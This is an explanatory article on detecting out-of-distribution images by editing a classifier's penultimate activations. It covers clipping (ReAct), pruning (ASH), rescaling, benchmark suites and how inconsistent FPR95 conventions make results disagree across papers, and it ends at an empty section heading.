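# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by editing a trained network's activations: methods, benchmarks and failures

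## How a trained classifier is turned into a detector

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a model's training data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution (ID). Most research concerns image classifiers. A network trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes will assign one of those classes to any input, even pure noise or an animal that isn't among them. A detector estimates whether the input is similar enough to the training data for the label to be meaningful. If it isn't, the surrounding system can fall back on a cautious default or refer the input to a person. In most benchmarks, the OOD inputs are images of classes that were not in the training data.

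Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection overlaps with neighbouring fields, and researchers often use the fields' names interchangeably. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), open-set recognition usually holds back some classes of a single dataset as the unknowns, whereas OOD detection usually takes its unknowns from another dataset. Anomaly detection may start from unlabelled training data that already contain a few anomalies.

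One family of OOD detectors edits a network's activations as an input passes through it, then computes a score from the output. Almost all the evidence for these methods comes from image classifiers. Exceptions include *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), which deals with recognizing radio transmitters.

### From image to logits

An image classifier is a stack of layers, each of which turns one array of numbers into another, called its activations. In ResNet-50, a standard network for photographs, the stage before the last layer averages each of 2,048 feature maps into a single number. Those 2,048 numbers are the penultimate activations, written **a**. The smaller MobileNetV2 has 1,280.

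The last layer is linear. It multiplies **a** by a table of weights W, which has one row per class, and adds a constant for each class, b. The result, W**a** + b, is the list of logits, one per class. Each logit is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, so an activation counts toward a class if its weight is positive and against it if its weight is negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. With two classes, logits of 8 and 2 become probabilities of 0.9975 and 0.0025.

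The network applies simple non-linear functions between the linear steps. The most common is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, t), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In a ResNet the penultimate activations come after a ReLU, so none of them is negative. A vision transformer such as ViT-B/16 has no ReLU at that point, and many of its penultimate activations are negative.

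Many networks also contain batch normalisation layers. Each layer subtracts a mean from each channel, divides by a standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images, but at test time the layer uses fixed averages stored from training. It therefore normalises an unfamiliar image using statistics from the training images.

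### Why an unfamiliar image can get a confident label

Softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, with no option for an input that belongs to none of them. They also depend only on the differences between logits, so if one class leads the others by a few points, its probability is close to 1 whether its logit is 8 or 80.

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its predicted digit an average probability of 91%.

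*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a ReLU classifier's confidence can get arbitrarily close to 1 on inputs far from its training data. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, αx eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Except in very unusual networks, these rates differ between classes, so the top class's lead grows without limit and its probability tends to 1.

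Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. To test whether high confidence persists within those limits, they scaled up noise images until a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) reached 99.9% confidence, then forced the pixels back into the valid range. The network still gave 99.9% of the resulting images a confidence above 95%. It was less confident on ordinary unfamiliar images, giving its top class a mean probability of 0.800 on photographs of house numbers, compared with 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images. House numbers belong to none of the ten classes, so 0.800 is far too high, but it is lower than 0.949, and a detector can use the difference.

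### Scores and the threshold

A post-hoc detector uses an already trained network and leaves its weights unchanged. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) counts a method as post-hoc even if it needs statistics from the training data or extra gradient computations, as long as it involves no retraining and no auxiliary OOD dataset. The detector computes a single number, the score S(x), for each image and compares it with a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold, the detector accepts the image as ID; otherwise it flags the image as OOD.

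Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score, the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the network gives its predicted class. This score has a weakness when there are many classes. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, includes classes that look very much alike, so the network may split the probability for a familiar image among several of them, which lowers the score. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore dropped the softmax step and used the maximum logit as the score.

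The energy score takes in all the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, compute the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits:

energy score = log(exp(logit 1) + exp(logit 2) + … )

A higher energy score marks an input as more familiar. The score is the negative of the energy as defined in physics and by Liu and colleagues, under which familiar inputs have low energy. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the maximum logit minus the energy score. Both terms tend to be higher for ID images, so the subtraction removes much of the difference between ID and OOD images. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 image and a house-number image have softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99, and energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11, respectively.

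In practice the energy score stays close to the maximum logit, because the largest term dominates the sum of exponentials. Kim and colleagues found that on ResNet-50 the top logit makes up 97.6% of the energy score on average for ID images and 92.3% for OOD images.

Liu and colleagues argue that familiar images have larger logits because training raises the energy score of the training images. This argument is weaker than it seems, because the training loss depends only on differences between logits. A network could add any constant to all the logits of an image, shifting its energy score by that constant, without changing the loss. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) gives a more concrete explanation. It treats each penultimate activation as a detector of some learned visual feature. An object of an unknown class shows fewer of the features that the known classes share,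 so fewer units respond strongly and the weighted sums that form the logits are smaller. In a network trained on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, images of those six had about ten activations above 1 on average, and images of the other four had about six. On this account, logit scores detect new objects only through the absence of familiar features.

Logit scores are still vulnerable to the problem described by the theorem of Hein and colleagues. If the top logit's rate of change along the ray αx is positive, the maximum logit and the energy score also grow without limit as α increases. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class to the network to guarantee against arbitrarily high confidence, but this changes the network, so the method is not post-hoc.

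### AUROC and FPR95

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) measures how well a score separates ID from OOD images. It equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. Suppose four ID images score 9, 8, 6 and 4, and three OOD images score 7, 5 and 3. The ID image scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and a value below 50% means that the detector tends to score OOD images higher than ID images.

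FPR95 is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. Setting this threshold requires no OOD data. With twenty ID images, the threshold is the second-lowest ID score, so nineteen pass. If six of ten OOD images also reach it, FPR95 is 60%, and a lower value is better. ID is the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD image accepted as ID.

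FPR95 and AUROC can give conflicting results because FPR95 depends on the ID images that look least familiar, while AUROC depends on all of them. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Liu and colleagues, replacing maximum softmax probability with the energy score cut the average FPR95 over six OOD test sets from 51.0% to 33.0% but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On the test set of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8% while AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%.

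The number of classes also matters. Hendrycks and colleagues found almost no difference between maximum logit and maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, with AUROCs of 90.2% and 90.1%. On a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, maximum logit reached 85.8% and maximum softmax probability reached 76.0%.

Post-hoc scores sacrifice some detection accuracy. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network to assign low energy scores to a large collection of outlier images, and average FPR95 dropped from 33.0% to 3.3%. Post-hoc methods are appealing because they need no outliers or extra training, and many people who deploy a network have access to neither.

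### An example with six units

A tiny network with six penultimate activations and two classes shows how the energy score can fail. The logit of class A is the sum of units 1 to 3, the logit of class B is the sum of units 4 to 6, and b is zero. The input **u** is familiar and belongs to class A, while the input **v** belongs to neither class.

| | Familiar input **u** | Unfamiliar input **v** |
|---|---|---|
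| Activations | (3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0) | (7, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Logit of class A | 8 | 10 |
| Logit of class B | 2 | 0 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.9975 | 0.99995 |
| Energy score | about 8.0 | about 10.0 |

All three scores are higher for the unfamiliar input **v** than for the familiar input **u**, so any threshold that accepts **u** also accepts **v**. If these two inputs were the whole test set, the AUROC would be 0%.

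Dietterich and Guyer's way of looking at activations would have given the right order, since **u** has five active units and **v** has three. But the logit adds up the sizes of the activations instead of counting active units, and unit 1 of **v** is very large. Without unit 1, the logit for class A would also give the right order, with 5 for **u** and 3 for **v**.

The numbers in the preceding example are made up, but the situation is common. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) observed in *ReAct* that OOD images tend to produce unusually high activations in a few penultimate units of a ResNet-50. On that network, trained on ImageNet, the energy score had an average AUROC of 86.2% over four OOD test sets, which means it ranked about one in seven pairs of in-distribution and OOD images in the wrong order. Its average FPR95 was 58.4%, so a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted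 more than half of the OOD images.

### Where the edit comes in

*Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual recipe in four steps: train a network on ID data and freeze it, give it OOD data, compute a score from its output, and measure how well the score separates ID from OOD data. With activation editing, the detector replaces **a** with an edited vector f(**a**) before computing the score. It then runs the last layer on f(**a**) and takes the energy score of the output, W f(**a**) + b. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) classes such edits as score-enhancing methods because they need another method to supply the score. The same function f applies to every image, because it isn't known in advance which ones are unfamiliar. For the pair above,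 a useful edit has to bring **v** below **u**, either by lowering **v** more than **u** or by raising **u** more than **v**.

There are four main ways to do it:

- Clipping sets a ceiling c and lowers every activation above it to c, which is the rule min(a, c) that Sun and colleagues introduced under the name ReAct.
- Pruning sets the smaller activations of an image to zero and keeps the largest, as in the method of Djurisic and colleagues, known as ASH.
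- Rescaling multiplies the activations by a factor computed from the image's own activations; in the method SCALE the factor is exp(r), where r is the sum of all activations divided by the sum of the largest ones.
- Replacement by a fitted function passes the activations through a function whose shape comes from the activations of training images, and Guglielmo and Masana go as far as overwriting an image's activations, rank by rank, with the average sorted values of ID images.

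## The benchmarks and what their numbers mean

A benchmark for OOD detection combines a trained network, a set of ID test images and several sets of OOD images. Researchers run the detector on each OOD set separately and report the average. Most papers on activation editing use one of two collections of OOD sets, and comparing averages between the two collections makes little sense. Even averages over the same collection are not always comparable, because papers differ in the networks they use and, very probably, in how they compute FPR95.

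### The older suite

Sun and colleagues tested ReAct with ImageNet as the ID data and four OOD sets: iNaturalist (photographs of living species), SUN and Places (both scenes) and Textures (patterned surfaces). They used only categories that don't overlap with ImageNet's thousand classes. Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH on the same four sets, but copied the results for the energy score and ReAct from the earlier paper instead of rerunning those methods. The copied results may not be exactly comparable with the ASH results. Sun and colleagues report an ImageNet accuracy of 75.08% for the unedited ResNet-50, while Djurisic and colleagues report 76.13%, so the two teams may have used slightly different weights or prepared the images differently.

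For CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, both teams used the same six OOD sets: house numbers (SVHN), cropped and resized versions of the scene collection LSUN, another scene collection called iSUN, Places365 and Textures. But they used different networks, so their results can't be compared directly. On CIFAR-10, the energy score had an FPR95 of 35.60% with the ResNet-18 that Sun and colleagues trained, and 26.55% with the DenseNet-101 that Djurisic and colleagues used. ReAct lowered the ResNet-18 figure to 32.91%, which is still worse than the energy score alone on the DenseNet-101, even though both papers found that ReAct helps.

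### OpenOOD v1.5

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is a framework that fixes the test sets and supplies trained networks, so different teams can run their methods under the same conditions. It divides the OOD sets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how close their content is to the training classes.

| ID data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
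| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet, and a 200-class subset of it | SSB-Hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

MNIST contains handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in CIFAR. SSB-Hard's classes are close to ImageNet's, and OpenImage-O is a varied collection of photographs. OpenOOD also has tests that count corrupted ID images as ID.

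Only iNaturalist and Textures appear in both ImageNet suites. The newer suite drops the two scene collections and adds OpenImage-O and two near-OOD sets, SSB-Hard and NINCO. The near-OOD sets are much harder. Guglielmo and Masana report that, with ResNet-50, the energy score has an AUROC of 72.08% on SSB-Hard and 79.70% on NINCO, but between 88% and 91% on each far-OOD set.

Activation editing also helps less on near-OOD images. ASH-S is the variant of ASH that prunes small activations and multiplies the rest by a scaling factor. In the same results, it raises AUROC from 90.63% to 97.71% on iNaturalist and from 88.70% to 97.87% on Textures, but only from 72.08% to 74.59% on SSB-Hard, a near-OOD set. The four sets in the older suite all contain species, scenes or textures, so an average over them can overstate how much an edit would help with classes that resemble the training data.

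### Familiar objects in the OOD sets

An OOD set can contain objects from classes the network was trained on. Removing overlapping categories, as Sun and colleagues did, doesn't entirely prevent this, because a photograph can show more than its category label names. A photograph labelled "kitchen" may well show a refrigerator, which is an ImageNet class. If the detector classifies that photograph as in-distribution, the benchmark counts an error, even though the network was trained to recognise refrigerators. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") to avoid this problem, and described it in *In or Out? Fixing ImageNet Out-of-Distribution Detection Evaluation*.

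Such contamination can make even a perfect detector look flawed. Suppose that 20% of the images in an OOD set actually show ID objects, and that a detector scores those images like other ID images and scores every genuine OOD image below every ID image. A threshold that accepts 95% of ID images also accepts 95% of the mislabelled ones, so the detector's measured FPR95 is 19%. Its measured AUROC is 90%, because it ranks the mislabelled images no better than chance. A detector could get a better result only by rejecting objects it should accept.

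In the older suite, ASH-S has an FPR95 of 39.78% on Places and 11.49% on iNaturalist. Familiar objects in the Places photographs might explain part of the difference, but the published figures don't show how much.

### Three results for the same method

The following table gives the average results of the energy score and ASH-S on ResNet-50 in three papers.

| Paper | OOD sets | Energy: AUROC | Energy: FPR95 | ASH-S: AUROC | ASH-S: FPR95 |
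|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Djurisic and colleagues | older suite, four sets | 86.17% | 58.41% | 95.12% | 22.80% |
| Guglielmo and Masana | OpenOOD, five sets | 84.03% | 50.46% | 89.68% | 35.05% |
| Kim and colleagues | OpenOOD, five sets | 83.71% | 64.91% | 89.53% | 40.20% |

By these figures, ASH-S lowers the FPR95 of the energy score by 36, 15 or 25 percentage points, depending on the paper.

ASH-S does much better in its own paper because of the choice of OOD sets. On the two sets that all three papers use, the results are similar. Its FPR95 is 11.49%, 11.13% and 12.33% on iNaturalist, and 11.93%, 10.99% and 13.60% on Textures. The later papers' averages are higher mainly because they include NINCO and SSB-Hard, where Guglielmo and Masana found FPR95s of 53.09% and 71.43%, and Kim and colleagues found 63.51% and 80.89%.

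It is harder to explain why the last two papers disagree with each other. They use the same five OOD sets and agree almost perfectly on AUROC, yet their FPR95 for the energy score differs by more than 14 points. The percentile p can't be the reason, since the energy score has no such setting. (For ASH-S, both teams chose p with the help of separate OOD images.)

The two teams almost certainly used the same network weights, so the weights are unlikely to explain the discrepancy. Both used ResNet-50 weights from torchvision, a public library of trained networks. More than one set of these weights exists, and Kim and colleagues don't name the version they used. But different weights would also change AUROC, and the two papers' AUROCs for ASH-S are within 0.01 points of each other on iNaturalist, NINCO, SSB-Hard and OpenImage-O. Two separately trained networks would be very unlikely to agree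 so closely on four sets.

Textures is an exception. The energy score has an AUROC of 88.70% in one paper and 86.74% in the other, and the results for ASH-S and SCALE also differ between the papers by almost a point. The teams may have used different selections of the Textures images or prepared them differently. That could explain a small part of the disagreement, but not the disagreement on the other four sets.

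### Which class counts as positive

Unlike AUROC, FPR95 depends on which class counts as positive. Kim et al. and Djurisic et al. both count ID as positive, so their false positives are OOD images that the detector accepts. If OOD is the positive class, the threshold flags 95% of OOD images, and FPR95 is the share of ID images flagged by mistake. That threshold is less useful in practice, because setting it requires a sample of the OOD images that the detector will receive.

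The two versions can differ widely. Suppose twenty ID images score 1, 2, 3, ..., 20, and twenty OOD images all score between 4 and 5.

- With ID as positive, the threshold is 2, which accepts nineteen of the twenty ID images. It also accepts every OOD image, so FPR95 is 100%.
- With OOD as positive, the threshold lies between 4 and 5. It flags only four of the ID images, so FPR95 is 20%.

AUROC is 80% in both cases. The gap arises because the ID scores are much more spread out than the OOD scores, so the lowest ID scores fall below all the OOD scores.

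Real energy scores on ImageNet have a similar pattern. Guglielmo and Masana report a mean of 17.16 and a standard deviation of 4.38 for ID images, and a mean of 11.39 and a standard deviation of 1.77 for iNaturalist. Their FPR95 is lower than Kim and colleagues', as expected if Guglielmo and Masana counted OOD as positive and Kim and colleagues counted ID as positive.

They define FPR95 only as the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%, which fits either version. Their formula for the detector contradicts their explanation of it, so it doesn't settle which version they mean. The formula assigns the label 0 to inputs with high scores, but they write that 0 means OOD and that OOD inputs have low scores.

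However, we can estimate both versions of FPR95 from the means and standard deviations they report if we assume a shape for the score distributions. For the table below, we assume that the distributions are log-normal, meaning that the logarithms of the scores follow a bell curve, so the scores have a longer tail at the high end.

| OOD set | Reported by Guglielmo and Masana | Estimate with OOD as positive | Reported by Kim and colleagues | Estimate with ID as positive |
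|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard | 76.5% | 76% | 83.8% | 83% |
| NINCO | 60.6% | 60% | 77.6% | 80% |
| iNaturalist | 31.3% | 29% | 53.8% | 56% |
| Textures | 45.8% | 48% | 52.2% | 52% |
| OpenImage-O | 38.1% | 37% | 57.1% | 57% |
| Average | 50.5% | 50% | 64.9% | 66% |

Every estimate is within three points of the reported figure. The same assumption also reproduces Guglielmo and Masana's AUROCs to within about one point, which is a useful check because AUROC doesn't depend on which class is treated as positive. The close match depends partly on the assumed shape. With ordinary bell curves, the averages would be 43% with OOD as positive and 81% with in-distribution as positive, which are much further from the reported values but in the same order.

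The CIFAR-10 results provide a second test because the OOD scores vary more than the ID scores, the reverse of the previous case. Guglielmo and Masana report a standard deviation of 1.51 for the energy scores of ID images and 1.83 for those of CIFAR-100 images, the nearest OOD set. Counting OOD as positive should therefore give the higher FPR95, and it does. Guglielmo and Masana, who count OOD as positive, report 66.60% for the energy score on CIFAR-100 images, while Kim and colleagues, who count ID as positive, report 53.82%. The log-normal estimates, 69% and 35%, are less accurate here but in the right order. A difference in network quality would not explain the gap, since the network with the higher FPR95 also has the slightly higher AUROC, at 86.36% compared with 85.00%.

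Guglielmo and Masana therefore very likely counted OOD as positive. They ran their experiments with OpenOOD, so this choice probably came from OpenOOD's metric code. Neither paper says which class that code treats as positive, though, so this remains an inference from the numbers.

### When the ranking of methods changes

If every method's FPR95 rose or fell by the same amount, the choice of positive class would be a nuisance but would not affect which method looks best. On CIFAR-10 it apparently does. Both papers find almost no difference in average AUROC between the maximum softmax probability and the energy score. But the average FPR95 points in opposite directions:

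| Average on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, Guglielmo and Masana | 89.83% | 90.00% |
| AUROC, Kim and colleagues | 89.51% | 89.64% |
| FPR95, Guglielmo and Masana | 37.21% | 48.24% |
| FPR95, Kim and colleagues | 51.72% | 40.38% |

The maximum softmax probability has the best FPR95 in the first paper, and the energy score has the best in the second. The second paper's ranking agrees with the CIFAR-10 results of Liu and colleagues.

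The positive class may not be the only cause of this reversal. Guglielmo and Masana averaged over three trained networks, while Kim and colleagues used one, and retraining the same architecture can change FPR95 considerably. For the energy score, Guglielmo and Masana report a spread of 6.83 points around the average FPR95, but only 0.99 points around the average AUROC. On MNIST alone, the spread in FPR95 is almost 13 points. A difference of a few points in FPR95 between two methods on a single CIFAR-10 network is therefore weak evidence that one is better. Guglielmo and Masana's ImageNet results come from one ResNet-50, so they don't show how much the scores vary between training runs.

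Comparing results from different papers can also exaggerate an improvement. Guglielmo and Masana's method, Ranked Activation Shift, has an average FPR95 of 40.92% on ResNet-50. That is 24 points lower than the 64.91% that Kim and colleagues report for the energy score, but less than 10 points lower than the 50.46% that Guglielmo and Masana report for it. A method's FPR95 is informative only when compared with a baseline that the same team measured on the same network and OOD sets, with the same positive class. AUROC is safer to compare between papers, as long as the network and OOD sets are the same.

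## Clipping large activations: ReAct

In 2021, Sun and colleagues measured the mean and standard deviation of each penultimate-layer unit's activation in a ResNet-50, over many photographs from ImageNet and from iNaturalist. The means were nearly the same for all units on ImageNet, but on iNaturalist they varied widely, and a few units had means far above the rest. Other OOD datasets showed a similar pattern.

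A few very active units can raise a logit enough to make the network overconfident, as unit 1 of **v** does in the six-unit example. ReAct, short for rectified activations, limits their influence by replacing each penultimate activation a with min(a, c). All units share the same ceiling c, which is the p-th percentile of the activations on ID images. With p = 90, nine in ten ID activations lie below the ceiling, and on this ResNet-50 c is 1.00. (*TSRE*, a later method that *TSRE* (2025) describes, belongs to a group that instead fits a typical range to the activations, sometimes with both a floor and a ceiling for each channel.)

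With c = 3 in the six-unit example, the familiar input **u** = (3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 0) doesn't change, and its energy score stays at 8.0. The unfamiliar input **v** = (7, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0) becomes (3, 2, 1, 0, 0, 0). Its logit for class A drops from 10 to 6, and its energy score from 10.0 to 6.0, so the two inputs are now in the right order. Other ceilings work less well:

| Ceiling c | Energy score of **u** | Energy score of **v** | Lead of **u** |
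|---|---|---|---|
| none | 8.0 | 10.0 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

A ceiling c above 5 leaves too much of unit 1's activation, and one below 3 starts to cut the activations of **u** as well. At c = 1, every active unit counts the same, and the two inputs become hard to tell apart because both have three active units that support class A.

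### Results on ImageNet and elsewhere

On the ImageNet ResNet-50, ReAct with p = 90 lowered the average FPR95 from 58.41% to 31.43% and raised the average AUROC from 86.17% to 92.95%. The gain varied a lot between OOD sets:

| OOD set | FPR95, energy score | FPR95, with ReAct | AUROC, energy score | AUROC, with ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 55.72% | 20.38% | 89.95% | 96.22% |
| SUN | 59.26% | 24.20% | 85.89% | 94.20% |
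| Places | 64.92% | 33.85% | 82.86% | 91.58% |
| Textures | 53.72% | 47.30% | 85.99% | 89.80% |

The 25.05-point improvement reported in the abstract is relative to ODIN, an older detector that slightly perturbs the image and divides the logits by a constant before the softmax. The improvement over the energy score alone is 26.98 points. On MobileNetV2, Sun and colleagues found a smaller average improvement, from 62.39% to 45.02%. The result on Textures improved by almost 20 points with that network, compared with about 6 on ResNet-50, so the weak ResNet-50 result isn't due to the dataset alone.

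ReAct also works with other scores, though less well. On ImageNet it reduced the FPR95 of the maximum softmax probability from 66.95% to 58.28%. When clipping lowers all the logits by the same amount, the energy score drops but the softmax probabilities stay the same.

Clipping had more mixed results on CIFAR. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, average FPR95 fell from 71.93% to 59.61%, but on the cropped LSUN scenes it rose from 34.78% to 39.99%. With CIFAR-10, average FPR95 fell by less than 3 points, and on the same scenes it rose from 10.19% to 16.99%. The energy score already separated those scenes well without clipping.

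*OpenOOD v1.5* tested ReAct independently and also found a gap, calling the method extremely powerful on ImageNet but less competitive on CIFAR. Its AUROCs for ReAct average about 89.3% over the six CIFAR-10 test sets, while Guglielmo and Masana report 90.0% for the energy score without clipping. This comparison is across papers, and separately trained networks can easily differ by a point, but it gives no sign that ReAct helps on CIFAR-10.

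Even on ImageNet, ReAct helps mostly on far-OOD images. Its AUROC is 93.67% on OpenOOD's far-OOD sets and 77.38% on the near-OOD sets. The energy score averages 75.9% on near-OOD, based on Guglielmo and Masana's results, so clipping adds about 1.5 points there.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) reports a more negative result. It combines ReAct with nine scores computed from the logits or softmax probabilities, using VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks and a ceiling at the 90th percentile. On average, clipping made all nine scores worse on both networks, as measured by AUGRC, the risk from errors that a detector fails to catch. However, in 8 of 36 comparisons on VGG-13, all on CIFAR-100 or a variant of it, adding ReAct moved a score into the best-performing group.

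Tests outside image classification are rare. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (2026) applies ReAct to networks that classify imagined movements from brain recordings, again with p = 90. After correcting for multiple comparisons, it finds a significant improvement for only one detector on one dataset.

### Choosing the ceiling

Sun and colleagues tried seven values of p on the ImageNet ResNet-50. The results below are averages over the four OOD sets.

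| p | Ceiling c | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| no clipping | none | 58.41% | 86.17% |
| 99 | 2.25 | 44.57% | 90.45% |
| 95 | 1.50 | 35.39% | 92.39% |
| 90 | 1.00 | 31.43% | 92.95% |
| 85 | 0.84 | 34.08% | 92.05% |
| 80 | 0.72 | 41.51% | 89.54% |
| 65 | 0.50 | 74.62% | 74.14% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 74.70% | 57.55% |

Clipping only the top 1% of ID activations gives about half of the total improvement in FPR95. This fits the idea that a few very large activations cause much of the harm. The results change little between p = 85 and p = 95 but worsen quickly below that range. At p = 65 the detector is much worse than without clipping, as in the six-unit example when the ceiling is too low. Clipping also lowers classification accuracy, from 75.08% to 73.75% at p = 90.

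A detector's designer can't choose p from a table like this one, because making the table requires the test OOD sets. Sun and colleagues instead used images of pure noise, drawing each pixel value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. They chose p = 90, which gave the lowest FPR95 on the noise. Like real OOD images, noise produces unusually high activations in some of this network's penultimate units, so it is a reasonable stand-in for them. Here, the p chosen on noise was also the best on the four real sets.

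This may not carry over to other networks. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, compared three ways to choose ReAct's ceiling without real OOD images:

- The noise method uses random images, as in the original paper, but also tries three noise levels and selects among them.
- The adversarial method takes ID images and adds small changes that raise the network's training loss.
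- The held-out method leaves some classes out of training, trains several new networks on the rest, and treats the omitted classes as OOD.

The noise method gave the best AUROC on four of the five OpenOOD sets with the ImageNet ResNet-50, but the worst on all five with MobileNetV2. It also did badly with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set, its AUROC was 69.80%, compared with 78.16% for the held-out method. But it was slightly better than the held-out method on house numbers and clearly better on textures, so a ceiling that works for noise may work better for patterned surfaces than for unfamiliar objects.

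Mondal and colleagues also found that results depend considerably on the noise level, which is a second setting to choose. The held-out method avoids noise, but it requires retraining the network for each random choice of omitted classes, while ReAct itself needs no retraining. For CIFAR-10, they trained 50 networks, ten for each of five numbers of omitted classes.

### How much clipping removes

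To explain why ReAct works, Sun and colleagues calculate how much clipping lowers an activation on average. They assume an ID activation follows a rectified Gaussian distribution. This means drawing a number X from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then replacing it with zero if it is negative, as a ReLU does.

Clipping at a positive ceiling c changes the activation only if X is above c, and then it removes X − c. The expected reduction is therefore the average of X − c over the part of the distribution above c, with zero everywhere else. Integrating gives:

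expected reduction = σ φ(t) − (c − μ) (1 − Φ(t)), where t = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The ReLU doesn't affect the result because it only changes values below c.

Suppose μ = 0.5 and c = 1. With σ = 0.5, t is 1, and the expected reduction is 0.5 × 0.2420 − 0.5 × 0.1587, or about 0.042. With σ = 1, t is 0.5, and the expected reduction is 0.3521 − 0.5 × 0.3085, or about 0.198. Doubling σ makes the expected reduction almost five times as large. So if OOD activations have the same μ as ID activations but a larger σ, ReAct lowers the OOD activations more on average.

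The model of OOD activations also includes positive skew, meaning a longer tail at the high end. Sun and colleagues computed each unit's mean activation on each of the four OOD sets and plotted the distribution of these means for each set. In all four plots, the right tail was heavier than the left. They do not derive this pattern from how networks learn, and they acknowledge that its cause needs further study.

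To represent the skew, they join two halves of bell curves at μ. The lower half has width σ(1 + ε) and the upper half σ(1 − ε), so a negative ε stretches the upper half. The expected reduction becomes:

expected reduction = (1 − ε)² σ φ(s) − (1 − ε) (c − μ) (1 − Φ(s)), where s = (c − μ)/((1 − ε)σ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the earlier formula. With μ = 0.5, c = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.4, the reduction is about 0.137, compared with 0.042 without skew. Clipping therefore removes more when activations are more spread out or positively skewed.

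These formulas give the drop in the average activation, not its value after clipping. In the example without skew, the average before clipping is 0.542 for σ = 0.5 and 0.698 for σ = 1. Clipping lowers both to exactly 0.5, because the ReLU and the ceiling cut the bell curve at equal distances from its centre. This closes the gap between the two averages but does not reverse it. With the skewed distribution above, the average drops from 0.823 to 0.686 and remains higher than the ID average. For OOD images to score lower than ID images after clipping, another factor outside this model must contribute, such as a weaker match between the OOD images' active units and the weights of any one class.

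The rectified Gaussian is also only a rough fit to the ID activations. The ceilings in the table of p values are percentiles of these activations, so they can be used to check the fit. A normal distribution with the observed 10th and 90th percentiles, 0.06 and 1.00, would have a mean of 0.53, a standard deviation of 0.37 and a 99th percentile of about 1.4. The observed 99th percentile is 2.25. ID activations, taken over all units together, therefore have a long upper tail, although the model includes one only for OOD activations.

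Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, tested a similar Gaussian assumption with a chi-square test, which measures how far data depart from an assumed distribution. The average p-values (unrelated to the percentile p) ranged from 0.083 for iNaturalist to 0.296 for ImageNet. The researchers consider the assumption reasonable because these averages exceed 0.05, the usual cutoff for rejecting it. This standard is lenient, because if the assumption were exactly true, p-values would be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5. The calculation therefore gives a plausible direction for the effect of clipping, but its numbers are not predictions for a real network.

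### From activations to logits

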